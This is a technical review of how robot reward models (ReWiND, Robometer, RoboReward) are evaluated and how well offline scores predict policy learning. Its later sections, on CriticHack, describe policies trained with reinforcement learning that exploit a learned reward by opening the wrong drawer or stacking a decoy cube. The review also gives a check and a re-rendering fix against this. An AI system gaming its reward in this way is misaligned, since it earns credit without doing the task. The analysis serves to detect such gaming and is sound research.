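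Adding position codes to every frame raised alignment from 0.79 to 0.85 but lowered ranking from 0.82 to 0.71. The rise makes sense because the frame number closely tracks progress in a successful demonstration, but it also increases during a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues say ranking likely worsened because the model overfitted, learning to predict rising rewards regardless of the input.

That explanation is incomplete. Suppose a model gives a success an average score of 0.8 and a failure 0.4. A second model averages these scores with a clock that gives both videos 0.5, so its scores are 0.65 and 0.45. The gap has halved, but the order is the same. For the order to get worse, the model must also have become worse at judging the images. This could happen if the frame number explained so much of the training target that using the images could reduce the error only slightly.

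The evidence for this is thin. The drop in ranking is equivalent to four adjacent swaps over 17 tasks. Even if four tasks got worse and none got better, four changes would by chance all go the same way one time in eight. The altered model is also far from a pure clock, which would have an alignment of 1 and give every attempt the same score. A direct check would be to show each version a single frame repeated 16 times. If the score rises over the video, the model must be responding to position, because nothing else changes.

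### A hundred demonstrations that matter for ranking

Removing the Meta-World demonstrations has the largest effect. Alignment on the unseen tasks hardly changes (0.79 to 0.77), but the ranking score falls from 0.82 to 0.18, which is within the range expected from random ordering.

There are only 100 of these demonstrations, compared with about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment trajectories. But they make up a fifth of each training batch, so each one appears in training roughly 890 times as often as the average Open X-Embodiment trajectory.

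The effect is probably uneven because alignment compares frames within one video, while ranking compares separate videos. A model may only need to detect that the gripper is getting closer to something and then moving it to put the frames of a success in order. Ranking attempts requires it to estimate how far each one got, for example whether a simulated door is shut or slightly open. If a model's scores rise from 0.1 to 0.3 on a success and from 0.1 to 0.5 on a failure, its alignment on the success can be perfect even though it ranks the failure higher.

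The collapse in ranking may be partly specific to simulation. The version of ReWiND in *Position* was also trained only on Open X-Embodiment, and its rankings matched people's on at least 72% of pairs in real-robot pick-and-place tasks. Real scenes probably look more like its training data than Meta-World does. Still, someone who measured only alignment in Meta-World would conclude that recording demonstrations there was not worthwhile.

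### Video rewinding helps both measures

Video rewinding improves both measures. Without it, ReWiND's ranking score falls from 0.82 to 0.56 and its alignment score from 0.79 to 0.69.

Adding rewound videos affects ranking as intended. Without them, the targets rise throughout every training video that matches its instruction, so the model isn't trained to lower its score when a robot loses progress.

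The effect on alignment is more surprising, because a clean demonstration has no lost progress to detect. One possible explanation is that rewinding makes elapsed time a less reliable guide to the target, so the model has to learn more from the images. That would help most on new tasks, which fits the results. On the training tasks, alignment is 1.00 with or without rewinding.

Robometer shows the same pattern. Liang and colleagues found that removing rewinding lowered the model's correlation with time from 0.945 to 0.860 and its tau from 0.643 to 0.480 on the new recordings in RBM-EVAL-OOD. Both measures fell less when they removed either pairs of different tasks or pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task.

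### Adding comparisons to Robometer

Robometer's main ablation starts with a model trained only to predict progress. The next version also learns preferences by predicting which of two videos better satisfies an instruction. The third adds failed attempts to the training data. LIBERO-90 is a set of simulated tasks held out from training. The last column shows the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures.

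| Training | LIBERO-90: r | LIBERO-90: tau | New recordings: r | New recordings: tau | New recordings: score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On the new recordings, tau doubles while the correlation barely changes. The progress-only model has a correlation of 0.93, yet it gives successes a final score only 0.08 higher than failures. On LIBERO-90, adding preferences improves ranking but lowers the correlation.

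Training on progress alone compares each video only with its own elapsed time. Adding preferences also introduces a direct comparison between successes and failures.

The ranking test, though, uses Robometer's progress scores, not its preference output. The model computes each score from a single video, so preference training can help only by changing the network that both outputs share. Liang and colleagues suggest that comparisons give this network a more structured internal representation of reward. The results fit this explanation, but the ablation doesn't test it directly.

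The way the model learns preferences also matters. Robometer's network processes both videos together before choosing one. With the more common Bradley–Terry loss, the model scores each video separately and learns to score the better one higher. Using that loss, Robometer's tau was only 0.325, about the same as with progress training alone, and its correlation was 0.862.

### How far to trust Robometer's ablation

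The appendix's breakdown by source complicates the claim that correlation stays flat. There, the progress-only model averages 0.81 instead of 0.93, because it scores only 0.199 on recordings from the Trossen arms. Without those recordings, it would average 0.93. By these figures, the full training recipe improves both measures.

The full model improves on the progress-only model more consistently in ranking than in correlation. Tau, which measures ranking, rises by at least 0.23 on all six sources. The correlation rises on five but falls from 0.964 to 0.916 on the SO-101 arm, where tau rises from 0.533 to 0.867.

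The LIBERO-90 results probably overstate the benefit of failed attempts. The team made failures for both training and testing by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of failure. Adding failures also roughly doubled the LIBERO training set, from 1,709 trajectories to 3,638, so some of the gain could come from the extra data.

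There is no sign that a model has to sacrifice alignment to rank well. Doubling the weight of the progress loss relative to the preference loss lowered both measures on LIBERO-90 (correlation from 0.976 to 0.946 and tau from 0.919 to 0.875). Doubling the weight of the preference loss also lowered both, but by less.

The ablations in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* come closer to showing a trade-off, although they test sensitivity to retries rather than the ranking of rollouts. Replacing ReTVL's comparisons around retries with adjusted progress labels raised its correlation with time but made it less sensitive to mistakes. Removing the progress and success labels and keeping only the comparisons lowered the correlation from 0.987 to 0.929 but made ReTVL more sensitive to mistakes, with the share of retries with a higher score beforehand rising from 74% to 79%. These results cover only four tasks,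 and they are not fully independent evidence because ReTVL starts from Robometer's trained network.

### A model that learns to rise but not to rank

The widest gap between the two measures comes from RoboFAC, the collection of robot failures and corrections. Liang and colleagues used RoboFAC to train both Robometer and Qwen3-VL-4B, the general-purpose model Robometer is built on. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

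| Model | Correlation with time | Tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, no RoboFAC training | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL, LoRA | 0.70 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL, all weights | 0.73 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| Robometer, LoRA | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Robometer, all weights | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both Qwen models' scores correlate more strongly with time than those of Robometer without RoboFAC training. But the Qwen models give successes and failures almost the same final score, and their ranking is close to chance.

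Failures make up 88% of RoboFAC's 10,722 trajectories, so a shortage of them can't explain this, but a short training run might. Robometer's LoRA training used 4,000 examples (500 steps of eight), after about 416,000 in its original training. If the Qwen models had the same schedule, they had only 4,000 examples from which to learn to score videos almost from scratch, because the layers that produce their scores started with random weights. They may have learned the general rise over time first and needed much longer to learn what separates a failure from a success. Testing them at several points in a longer run would show whether ranking improves with more training.

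### Reading a paper that reports only one measure

A paper that reports only a high demo alignment has shown only that its model can put the frames of a success in order, a limit the survey by Liang and colleagues also notes. The model's ability to rank failures is still unknown, and a small gain in alignment over an earlier model may not be an improvement overall. A model with mediocre alignment can also rank well. ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment data has the lowest alignment of the six versions but the second-best ranking.

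A paper that reports only ranking doesn't show whether the reward can guide a policy during a task. A perfect success detector that returned 1 on the last frame of a success and 0 everywhere else would rank every success above every other attempt, but tie failures with near misses. With equal numbers of failures, near misses and successes, its tau-a would be 0.67, slightly above Robometer's 0.64, yet it would give a policy no guidance until the task was done. An alignment test would reveal this problem, because the detector's correlation with time over eight frames of a success would be only 0.58.

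Adding another test based on time doesn't make up for a missing ranking test. ReWiND's rephrasing test measures correlation with time under reworded instructions, and its scores across the six versions have a rank correlation of 0.84 with those for ordinary alignment. The version with a position code on every frame also scores higher than the original on this test, 0.78 to 0.74. If Zhang and colleagues had averaged only the alignment and rephrasing scores, they would have chosen to put a position code on every frame.

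## Whether test scores predict what a policy learns

Offline tests are useful only if the reward models that do well on them also train better policies. Zhang and colleagues checked this on eight of ReWiND's 17 unseen Meta-World tasks. ReWiND had the best offline scores and also trained the best policies, which succeeded 79% of the time after 100,000 steps, compared with roughly 40% for VLC. LIV-FT did worse than VLC, and the success rate of policies trained only on a bonus for success stayed close to zero.

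The 79% is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With eight tasks and three runs of each, six runs could have failed completely without changing it, and those six could be every run of two tasks.

On the real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%, while training with VLC raised it from 8% to 10%. VLC's small gain also fits its offline scores, because its correlation with time was 0.64 in simulation but only 0.20 on the robot. However, two of the five tasks were in the training data, so the robot result only partly tests generalisation to unseen tasks.

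### VLC ranks attempts badly but trains better policies

Zhang and colleagues chose VLC and LIV-FT for policy training because each was ReWiND's closest competitor on one of the offline measures. The experiment is therefore also a small test of which measure better predicts what a policy learns.

| Model | Demo alignment | Rollout ranking | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 79% |
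| VLC | 0.62 | −0.18 | about 40% |
| LIV-FT | 0.55 | 0.47 | below VLC |

Demo alignment ranks the three models correctly, but rollout ranking puts LIV-FT well above VLC. However, a random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six. VLC's −0.18 could also be due to chance, and it covers nine tasks on which nobody trained a policy.

The success bonus probably matters more. Every policy received the same bonus of 200 for succeeding, whichever reward model it learned from, and that should outweigh the reward for hovering near the goal. A reward model that scores near misses above successes therefore does little to harm what the policy learns here.

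The bonus can't lead the robot to its first success. For that, the policy needs a score that rises as the robot gets closer, and demo alignment tests for something close to this. If this explanation is right, the experiment is weak evidence of how much ranking would matter without an outside success signal.

### Robometer's policies

Liang and colleagues trained policies with the three versions of Robometer from their main ablation on two unseen LIBERO-90 tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained with a reward for success alone eventually succeed almost 100% of the time on both tasks, so the comparison is about learning speed. Policies learned faster with the full version, which was trained with preferences and failed attempts, than with the other two. They also learned two to four times as fast as with the success-only reward.

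The full version also has the best scores on both offline measures, so its win doesn't show which measure matters. In the other two versions, adding preferences to progress training lowered the correlation with time but raised tau. Liang and colleagues write that better offline scores consistently carried over to the policies, but for these two versions that can't be true of both measures.

Their experiment on the SO-101 arm separates the measures better. Policies learned from a fixed mixture of good and bad recordings, without making new attempts. On test recordings from the same collection, RoboReward 4B has a slightly higher correlation with time than Robometer (0.93 against 0.92) but a lower tau (0.70 against 0.87). Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, and policies trained with RoboReward did about as well as those trained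 with a reward for success alone.

In this comparison, the reward model that ranked recordings better also produced the better policy. This makes sense because learning from mixed recordings depends on identifying which ones to copy. The evidence is thin, because the two tau values come from 30 recordings. RoboReward's five grades also give a policy less guidance during an attempt.

A third experiment removed the outside success signal, so the reward model both supplied the rewards and determined when the task was done. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real Franka arm. On a task that involved taking a bowl out of a dish rack, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. With 20 trials each, that is 17 successes against 11, so the gap could be partly due to chance. The difference was clearer on a two-stage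 task with a pot and a lid, where success reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

During training, RoboReward labelled 51 attempts successful, but 45 of them had failed, often because the robot moved the wrong object. Robometer labelled 18 attempts successful, all correctly. RoboReward's offline scores (a correlation of 0.88 with time and a tau of 0.50) gave little indication that it would make so many errors. A test of success detection, like the one in *FailBench*, would have been more useful for predicting them.

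### Low error is not a guarantee

Lee and colleagues found the clearest numerical link between an offline score and policy learning. They took versions of one reward model from before training and from several stages during it, and measured each version's average error on held-out attempts at three simulated tasks. They then trained policies with each version. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83.

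These reward models had trained on attempts at the same three tasks, so the result doesn't cover unseen tasks. The versions also ranged from untrained to well trained, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Average error is probably less informative for choosing between two good reward models than the correlation of 0.83 suggests.

Average error can favour a model that is useless for training a policy. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a robot's progress on an eleven-step scale from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.302. If the test frames were spread evenly over the scale, always giving a score of 0.5 would produce an average error of 0.273. A policy can't learn which actions are better from a constant score, but the trained progress model did improve a policy on held-out simulated tasks, and by more than the paper's two other types of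 reward.

Fluri and colleagues (2025), cited in *CriticHack*, showed theoretically that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than the best possible policy.

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour from a reward model that has a low average error on a test set. Suppose the test set has 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores 990 of them perfectly. The other ten are failures that it scores 1 instead of 0, so its average error is 0.01. If that kind of failure is easier to produce than a success, a policy may learn to produce it every time and earn a perfect predicted reward without ever doing the task. The average error would not reflect this, because it covers only the attempts in the test set, and training changes which attempts the policy makes.

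A low error is still useful, but evaluators also need to know which attempts the model scores incorrectly and whether training will make those attempts more common.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

*CriticHack* answers that question for two simulated tasks. In the main one, a robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer open more than 20 mm further.

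The team started from a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using 5,040 attempts in each training run. The main reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt. Control runs instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The team took the outcome of every test attempt from the simulator's records, which the reward models never saw.

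The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

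Training with Robometer increased the success rate, but wrong-object failures rose just as much, and all five runs showed the same pattern. A team that tracked only the success rate would miss these failures. Training with the true reward increased success without a clear increase in wrong-object failures, so the fault lies with the learned reward, not the training algorithm.

The published recipe adds Robometer's progress scores and ends an attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. On simulated drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. In the bowl experiment, by contrast, Robometer made no false success calls. One possible reason is that the drawers look alike and differ mainly in position, whereas a bowl looks different from the objects around it.

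The effect also appeared on a real robot. The team ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each reward and no further training.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 | 10 |
| Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| True completion | 24 | 12 |

Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer more often than the policies trained on true completion, by 14.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference in successes is too small to draw a conclusion from.

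### How a good AUROC hides the problem

Robometer looked reliable before training. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts. Without ties, this would correspond to a tau-a of 0.70, which is better than its average on RBM-EVAL-OOD.

The 424 failures were of two very different kinds. In 72 of them, or 17%, the robot opened the wrong drawer. In the other 352, it mostly made little progress with any drawer. Because AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, it splits exactly into two parts:

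$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The numbers are

$$0.850 = 0.17\times 0.539 + 0.83\times 0.914$$

Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures well (AUROC 0.914), but it barely did better than guessing when the failure involved the wrong drawer (0.539). There were so few wrong-drawer failures that the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every one of them had scored above every success.

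Across the 20,992 attempts in the experiment with a second starting policy, Robometer's scores were worse than guessing at distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures (AUROC 0.372), although its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

The reporting is easy to fix, because anyone who has labelled the failures by type can compute a separate AUROC for each type from the scores they already have.

### Robometer doesn't know which drawer

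To find out why the scores were so close, the team kept the videos and changed the instruction. The next table shows Robometer's average success probabilities.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

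Robometer gives the videos low scores when the instruction is about the cup, but when the instruction names the top drawer, it scores videos of the middle drawer opening higher than videos of the top one. The middle-drawer videos even score higher under that instruction than under their own. RoboReward 8B makes a similar mistake. When the instruction names the top drawer, its average grade is 4.91 for the middle-drawer videos and 4.83 for the top-drawer ones. A counterfactual instruction test on these videos would have revealed the fault before any training.

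Trying to repair the reward by subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one makes it worse. The AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures falls to 0.19. The average difference is 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068 for a middle-drawer success and 0.619 − 0.602 = 0.017 for a wrong-drawer failure.

### Which outcomes will become more common

*CriticHack* explains the rise in wrong-object failures with a formula for training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under that trade-off is

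$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where τ is an attempt, π₀(τ) is how likely the starting policy was to make it, r(τ) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

From this it follows that, when training is gentle, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c changes at the rate

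$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all attempts. It doesn't have to score above success.

The calculation below illustrates this with the drawer figures. It sets β to 0.5 and, as a simplification, gives every attempt the average score for its outcome.

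| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Both successes and wrong-drawer failures grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures. In the real runs, they ended at about 27% and 25%.

Even a perfect result on rollout ranking would not rule this problem out. Suppose Robometer gave every success a score of 1 and left the other scores unchanged. It would then rank every success at or above every wrong-drawer failure. The average over all attempts would rise from 0.32 to 0.38, but wrong-drawer failures would still average 0.61, so gentle training would still make them more common. The effect of training also depends on how far a failure scores above the policy's average score.

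Strong training is different because the result then depends on the very highest scores. In some simpler experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each steering the robot differently. In one such experiment, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4, a drop the team would at least have noticed.

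### When two outcomes compete

The comparison with all attempts works only if a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt. This isn't true of the second task, in which the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy mostly picks a cube by its position, stacking whichever cube is where it tends to reach. Stacking the decoy is therefore an alternative to stacking the target, and the right comparison is between the average scores of those two outcomes.

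Robometer gives higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The team predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, and training raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the two cubes swapped and the reward model, instruction and objects unchanged, the team predicted the opposite. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and the success rate reached 88%.

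The swapped case also shows how the rule can go wrong. Decoy stacks there averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so a tester who used the drawer comparison would have predicted growth. Choosing the right comparison requires some understanding of how the policy behaves.

### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so *CriticHack* turns it into a check with four steps:

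1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts from video. In the Franka trials, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59 and all of the policy's attempts an average of 0.10, so Robometer would have failed the check there too.

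The next table shows the check's results. Its last column compares, in percentage points, the change in wrong-object failures with the change under the true reward. The second drawer policy had some earlier training on learned rewards.

| Task | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures | Change beyond true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | More* | 14% to 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward 8B | More | 14% to 26% | +9.7 |
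| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | More | 14% to 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | More* | 17% to 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | No increase | 14% to 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | Robometer | More | 20% to 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in second position | Robometer | No increase | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | No increase | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
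| Stacking, decoy in second position | Re-rendered Robometer | No increase | 20% to 0% | 0.0 |

*The team made this prediction after training.

All nine predictions were right, and seven of them were made in advance. They amount to fewer than nine independent tests, because four of the drawer experiments share one starting policy and all the stacking experiments share another. The stacking predictions are the most convincing, because the team made them before training and they went in both directions.

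The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. When the team reweighted the second drawer policy's attempts using a classifier trained on true outcomes, the rule predicted that the success rate would rise by 33 points, but it rose by 16. Fine-tuning can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which reweighting old attempts cannot account for.

The simpler experiments with fixed noise patterns also compared the rule with AUROC, a more familiar score. In the five drawer runs that used Robometer, the growth in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average reward and the overall average, and 0.10 with the AUROC of successes against those failures. Five runs can't establish much, but the result is consistent with the formula.

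### Hiding the wrong object from the reward model

If a reward fails the check, the reward has to change, because limiting how far training moves the policy doesn't solve the problem. With the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures had already started to rise at the first checkpoint, and they kept rising as the policy moved further from the starting policy.

The "re-rendered" reward in the table does this without any labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started and redraws the frames, which the same Robometer then scores. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving but the upper drawer staying shut. The average score for wrong-drawer failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes drops only from 0.64 to 0.61.

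Training on this reward matched training on the true reward on the drawer task. On the stacking task, it raised success from 19% to 82% and left no decoy stacks. On the real robot, the policies had 13 wrong-drawer failures in 120 trials, compared with 29 for ordinary Robometer.

The team also tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This rule was far too strict, because the starting policy also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on it cut successes from 88 to 25.

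Re-rendering can hide a robot's side effects from Robometer, a drawback that doesn't show up in these tasks. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer would get the same reward as a careful one, because the simulator would put the glass back before Robometer received the frames. The method also requires a simulator during training and a list of the objects named in each instruction.

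### How far the drawer result reaches

*CriticHack* fine-tuned full policies on only two simulated tasks, both of which include a tempting wrong object, and its robot trials cover only the drawer task. Other tasks may offer fewer opportunities for this kind of mistake. The drawer task may also not count as unseen, because Robometer's training data include simulated robots opening and closing drawers. The model is unlikely to be better at telling objects apart in a task it has never seen, but nobody has measured this.

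The check also covers only the kinds of failure that the tester thinks to label. To look for others, the tester can sort the starting policy's failures by score and watch the highest-scoring ones first. But this only reveals failures that occur during the test. A mistake that never appears in 512 attempts could still have a true rate as high as 0.6%, and a policy that makes it during training may learn to repeat it.
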